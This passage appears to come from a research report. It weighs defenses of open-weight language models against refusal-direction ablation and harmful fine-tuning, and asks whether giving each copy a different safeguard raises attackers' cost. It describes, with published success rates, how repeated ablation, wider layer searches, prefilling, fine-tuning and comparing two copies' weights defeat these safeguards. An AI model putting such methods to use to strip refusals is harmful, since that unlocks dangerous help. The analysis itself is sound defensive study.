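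One approach is to carry out the attack during safety training. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (ReFAT), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the refusal direction every few steps, removed it while the model processed some of the dangerous requests, and trained the model to refuse anyway. The model therefore has to learn other signs of danger. After ReFAT, ablation got harmful answers from Llama-3-8B for 10.4 percent of requests, down from 53.3 percent, and from Gemma-7B for 18.8 percent, down from 92.8 percent. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) uses a similar method that removes the direction at random during training. According to Young, this method cut the attack's success by about 95 percent.

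Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed how models refuse. ("Abliteration" is a common name for refusal-direction ablation.) They suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the signal in one direction, much as Labunets later argued about repeated opening words. They trained three models to respond to dangerous requests with a neutral overview of the topic, a clear refusal and the ethical reasons for it. After ablation, these models still refused 91 to 97 percent of dangerous requests, compared with 14 to 21 percent for the ordinary versions. Ablation also damaged the new models more. For example, it lowered the Llama-2 model's score on MMLU, the exam-style test, from 46.4 to 41.8 percent, while the ordinary version lost less than a point. The researchers tested no other attack.

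Decoys work differently, by misleading the attacker's estimate. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, took a few units that contribute little to the model and rewired them to add a large signal whenever a request looks dangerous. The signal is perpendicular to the refusal direction. Suppose the averages for dangerous and harmless requests differ by *ρ* along the refusal direction and by *δ* along the decoy. The cosine of the angle between the attacker's estimate and the refusal direction is then

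*ρ* / √(*ρ*² + *δ*²).

With *ρ* = 1 and *δ* = 10, this is about 0.1, so the attacker removes mostly decoy.

A small overlap isn't enough by itself, because removing the estimated direction still removes the whole difference between the two averages at the point where the attacker measured them. This may be why decoys in random directions barely helped, cutting the success rate of ablation on Llama-3-8B only from 85.1 to 72.3 percent. Decoys optimized against a simulated attack cut it to 1.8 percent. Each optimization run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, so a developer could easily make different decoys for every recipient.

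Another method looks even better suited to individual copies. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaced the activations that trigger refusal with random aliases and corrected the matrices that read them. Each copy could have its own aliases. But the method raised the refusal score after ablation by only 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the score by 14.70 points, yet the rate of harmful answers stayed about the same.

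Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to remove the difference that the attacker measures. Along the refusal direction, they defined the separation between the two kinds of request as

(difference between the averages)² / (sum of the variances).

INSEP uses a small add-on trained to reduce this number while keeping the model's answers the same. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the two kinds of request became almost indistinguishable along the estimated direction. Another direction still separated them nearly perfectly, but removing that one didn't stop the refusals either. Across eight models and five attacks, the average harm score (from 0 to 1) was 0.08 with INSEP and 0.50 without a safeguard.

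### Small changes to the attack

Researchers often first report how a safeguard performs against the attack it was built to stop. Muhamed and colleagues also tried other attacks on Llama-3-8B. One was an automated search for the most damaging edit to the weights. In another, the attacker removes a direction, estimates a new one on the edited model, and repeats this for up to eight rounds. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. For the repeated attack, it uses the round in which the most requests succeeded.

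| Safeguard | Single ablation | Automated search | Repeated ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | – |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| Decoys | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 |

Circuit Breakers and RepBend are two other methods that retrain a model's activations. For the repeated attack, the researchers used a version of the decoys with more varied signals.

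Young cites the drop from 88.7 to 18 percent for decoys. The improvement is real, but it applies to one attack on one model. ReFAT gave almost no protection against the same search, while RepBend nearly stopped it. Repeated ablation worked more than half the time on all four safeguards. An attacker facing a mixture of these four could therefore start with repeated ablation on every copy.

ReFAT also did poorly when Brugere and colleagues retrained it on other models, with an average harm score of 0.59, worse than having no safeguard. Against their own method on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, an attacker who measured activations at several places in the request, instead of only at its end, raised the worst harm score to 0.33. Extending the training to those places lowered it to 0.13.

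In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (November 2026), Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein examined a related idea in a controlled study. They trained a small Llama model to bring its average activations for dangerous and harmless requests closer together while keeping its outputs close to the original's. They then removed directions one at a time from each model, re-estimating each time, until they could be confident that it refused fewer than 30 percent of dangerous requests. This took 4 directions on the original model and 11 on the retrained one.

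That attack followed a common rule of ignoring the last fifth of the model's layers. When the researchers searched all the layers, the retrained model needed only 3 directions, while the original stayed above the threshold even after 20. A step-by-step search can do worse with more options, because the best choice at one step may lead to a poor combination. On a small Qwen model, the retrained version needed 1 direction and the original 2. The researchers trained only one model for each condition, so the exact counts may not replicate. Still, the training seems to have moved some of the refusal signal to layers that the first attack skipped, and an attacker can search those layers with the same method and more computing time.

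### Safeguards against fine-tuning

Other safeguards, such as TAR, are meant to withstand harmful fine-tuning. TAR trains a model against simulated tampering so that it still tends to refuse after an attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers could not remove such safeguards even with hundreds of training steps.

SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*ᵦ the gradient on harmless ones. The developer trains the model to minimize

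cos(*g*ₕ, *g*ᵦ),

so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. A training step that improves the harmful answers then makes the harmless ones worse. Both methods differ from the locks on training discussed earlier, which try to make all fine-tuning slow or expensive.

Claims of this kind have a poor record. According to Young, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2024 paper by Qi, Wei and colleagues, found that small changes to an attack can reverse such claims. The tests by Rosati and colleagues are consistent with this finding, since larger training steps were enough to defeat TAR and nine other defenses.

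In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers may not need to train the model. The researchers tried refusal-direction ablation on versions of Llama-3.1-8B protected with TAR or SEAM, editing one layer at a time at several strengths. They counted a request as successful if any of the 96 resulting edits produced a harmful answer. The table shows the percentage of successful requests before and after ablation.

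| Safeguard | First set of requests | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM offered little protection because ablation needs no gradient on harmful answers. Kuo and colleagues report success rates of 16 to 96 percent across several models for ablation and for prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. On the 8-billion-parameter models, prefilling alone added less than 10 percentage points.

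TAR's results are less certain than they appear in the table. Another table in the paper lists 68 percent for the second set and 77 percent for the third, and a separate experiment with the first set produced 83 percent instead of 26. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4 percent, so some of the model's apparent safety may come from its loss of ability.

Kuo and colleagues proposed Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART), which simulates ablation during training. At each step, the method finds the layer where ablation most increases harmful answers, applies it there, and trains the edited model to give fewer such answers. The next table shows success rates on Llama-3.1-8B, in percent.

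| Safeguard | Harmful fine-tuning | Refusal-direction ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART helped against ablation but not against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, though either attack still worked on a large share of the requests.

Safeguards against ablation likewise tend to fail under fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model seven different safeguards in turn, then briefly fine-tuned each version on harmful data. These are the harm scores for five of them:

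| Safeguard | Worst ablation-type attack | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| INSEP | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| ART | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Random aliases | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| ReFAT | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Booster | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The safeguards differed greatly under ablation, but after fine-tuning all seven were within 0.07 of the model with no safeguard. The researchers tested only one small model, and they included the test mainly to explain why they left fine-tuning out of their comparison. This is still the most relevant result here, because it shows that one recipe worked about equally well on copies whose safeguards operate in quite different ways.

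### Counting kinds of safeguard

Suppose a developer spreads *K* kinds of safeguard over *N* copies, and that procedure *k*, which defeats kind *k*, takes *D*ₖ hours to develop. An attacker who doesn't know which kind a copy has can run every procedure and keep the best result. If a run takes *r* hours and checking the result takes *v* hours, the total work is at most

*D*₁ + … + *D*_K + *N*·*K*·(*r* + *v*).

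With five kinds of safeguard, 1,000 hours of development for each, *r* = 2, *v* = 1 and 100 copies, attackers need 6,500 hours in total. A single kind would take them 1,300 hours, and full diversity would take 100,000. Five kinds therefore take five times as long to defeat as one, but only 6.5 percent as long as full diversity. With 10,000 copies, this share falls to about 1.6 percent, because attackers still develop only five procedures.

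Five is also an upper limit. If one procedure defeats all five kinds, as harmful fine-tuning might, the attackers are back to 1,300 hours.

An attacker can easily automate the check by running the edited copy on some harmful requests and counting the useful answers. Kuo and colleagues found that such a small trial narrows the search considerably. Against SEAM, the five edits that did best on separate trial requests had success rates of 69, 95 and 90 percent on the three sets, compared with 73, 96 and 93 percent for all 96 edits.

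Changing the random numbers used to train one kind of safeguard adds little protection, because the recipe takes new measurements from each copy. Brugere and colleagues trained each safeguard three times on a Qwen model with different random numbers, then recomputed the ablation-type attacks for each copy. They gave each copy a score from 0 to 1 that combines safety, answer quality and knowledge. For six of the seven safeguards, the standard error of the average score was below 0.04. If new random numbers could stop a recipe, the scores should have varied much more.

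The exception was the method with random aliases, which had an average score of 0.42 and a standard error of 0.20. Its copies gave coherent responses only 54 percent of the time on average, so some of the variation may reflect how badly the method damaged each copy rather than useful diversity.

Giving each copy different decoys could even help attackers who compare their copies. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have the model from before the decoys were added. Their method leaves most weights unchanged, so if two recipients had the same model with different decoys, they could subtract one set of weights from the other to find the units the developer had edited, then switch those units off. Giving each copy a different layout would make the comparison harder, but attackers with both copies could first align the layouts.

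A mixture of safeguards helps only if the developer can invent new kinds with little effort and each kind takes new research to break. The evidence on the first condition is discouraging. Besides decoys, Muhamed and colleagues tried 14 other ways of editing a finished model. Several failed as soon as the attacker re-estimated the refusal direction. For instance, rotating that direction still left the attack with a 68 percent success rate. Other edits blocked the attack but badly damaged the model. In a comparison of eight methods on seven models, only decoys reliably kept the success rate of single ablation below 10 percent.

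The second condition looks no easier to meet. Attackers defeated many of these safeguards by repeating a measurement, searching more layers or switching to fine-tuning. None of these changes is specific to one copy, and some work on several kinds of safeguard.

Mixing safeguards can also weaken protection if attackers share tampered models. Suppose three kinds of safeguard take 200, 1,000 and 3,000 hours to defeat. If the developer spreads all three across recipients, someone with the weakest kind can remove it in about 200 hours and upload the result. If every recipient got the strongest kind, the first break would take 3,000 hours. The mixture makes sense only if the developer can't tell which safeguard is strongest, or if recipients can't exchange models.

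### Testing every variant

The developer also has to make sure that each variant is safe and useful. A safeguard that works well on one model can make another worse. In the comparison by Brugere and colleagues, every method except their own, INSEP, had a lower overall score than the unprotected model on at least one of the eight base models. ReFAT scored lower on five. They ran the competing methods at their published settings, and most improved with tuning, so the comparison probably favors INSEP. But tuning also adds to the developer's work.

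A model can have a low harm score because it is broken. One version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had a harm score of 0.003, but it refused 86 percent of harmless requests. A version of Gemma scored 0.007 because it rarely gave a direct answer to anything. The developer therefore has to test ordinary answers, knowledge and refusal of harmless requests, as well as resistance to attack.

Brugere and colleagues measured harm 11 times for each model they trained, covering five attacks and repeating three of them. At that rate, a developer with 1,000 individually trained variants would need 11,000 harm measurements, in addition to the quality tests. Copies that failed would need to be retrained and tested again.

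To save work, the developer could train and test a few models, one for each kind of safeguard, and give every recipient one of them in a different layout. Copies with the same safeguard would behave identically apart from rounding, so the developer would not have to repeat the full evaluation for each recipient. But this also fixes *K* at a small number, which helps the attacker.

Attackers have less to check than the developer, who needs every copy to be acceptable. They need only one copy that works for their purpose, so they can discard failed attempts and ignore faults that would bother ordinary users, such as a loss of skill in subjects the attackers don't care about.

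### Copies that lack different knowledge

All these safeguards restrict the use of abilities that the model still has. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will require eliminating the harmful knowledge. A developer can try to do this by filtering dangerous material out of the original training data. An attacker who removes the refusals then gets a model that answers but lacks the knowledge to be useful.

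In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it.

To tamper with a filtered model, an attacker needs a recipe that restores the missing knowledge, either by collecting the relevant texts and training the model on them or by letting the model look them up while it runs. Collecting the texts adds to *D*, and the longer training adds to *r*. Filtering therefore provides a real benefit, probably larger than most of the safeguards above provide against fine-tuning.

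However, the benefit doesn't depend on the copies being different. Teaching a new copy takes about as long as teaching one the attacker has already studied, so the diversity factor stays at 1.

The developer could even remove different knowledge from different copies. Suppose copy A lacks dangerous knowledge about viruses and copy B lacks dangerous knowledge about chemical weapons. Someone with copy A who wants help with viruses could ask a person with copy B, or train copy A on copy B's answers. Giving every recipient a model without either kind of knowledge would be safer and would require one original training run instead of two.
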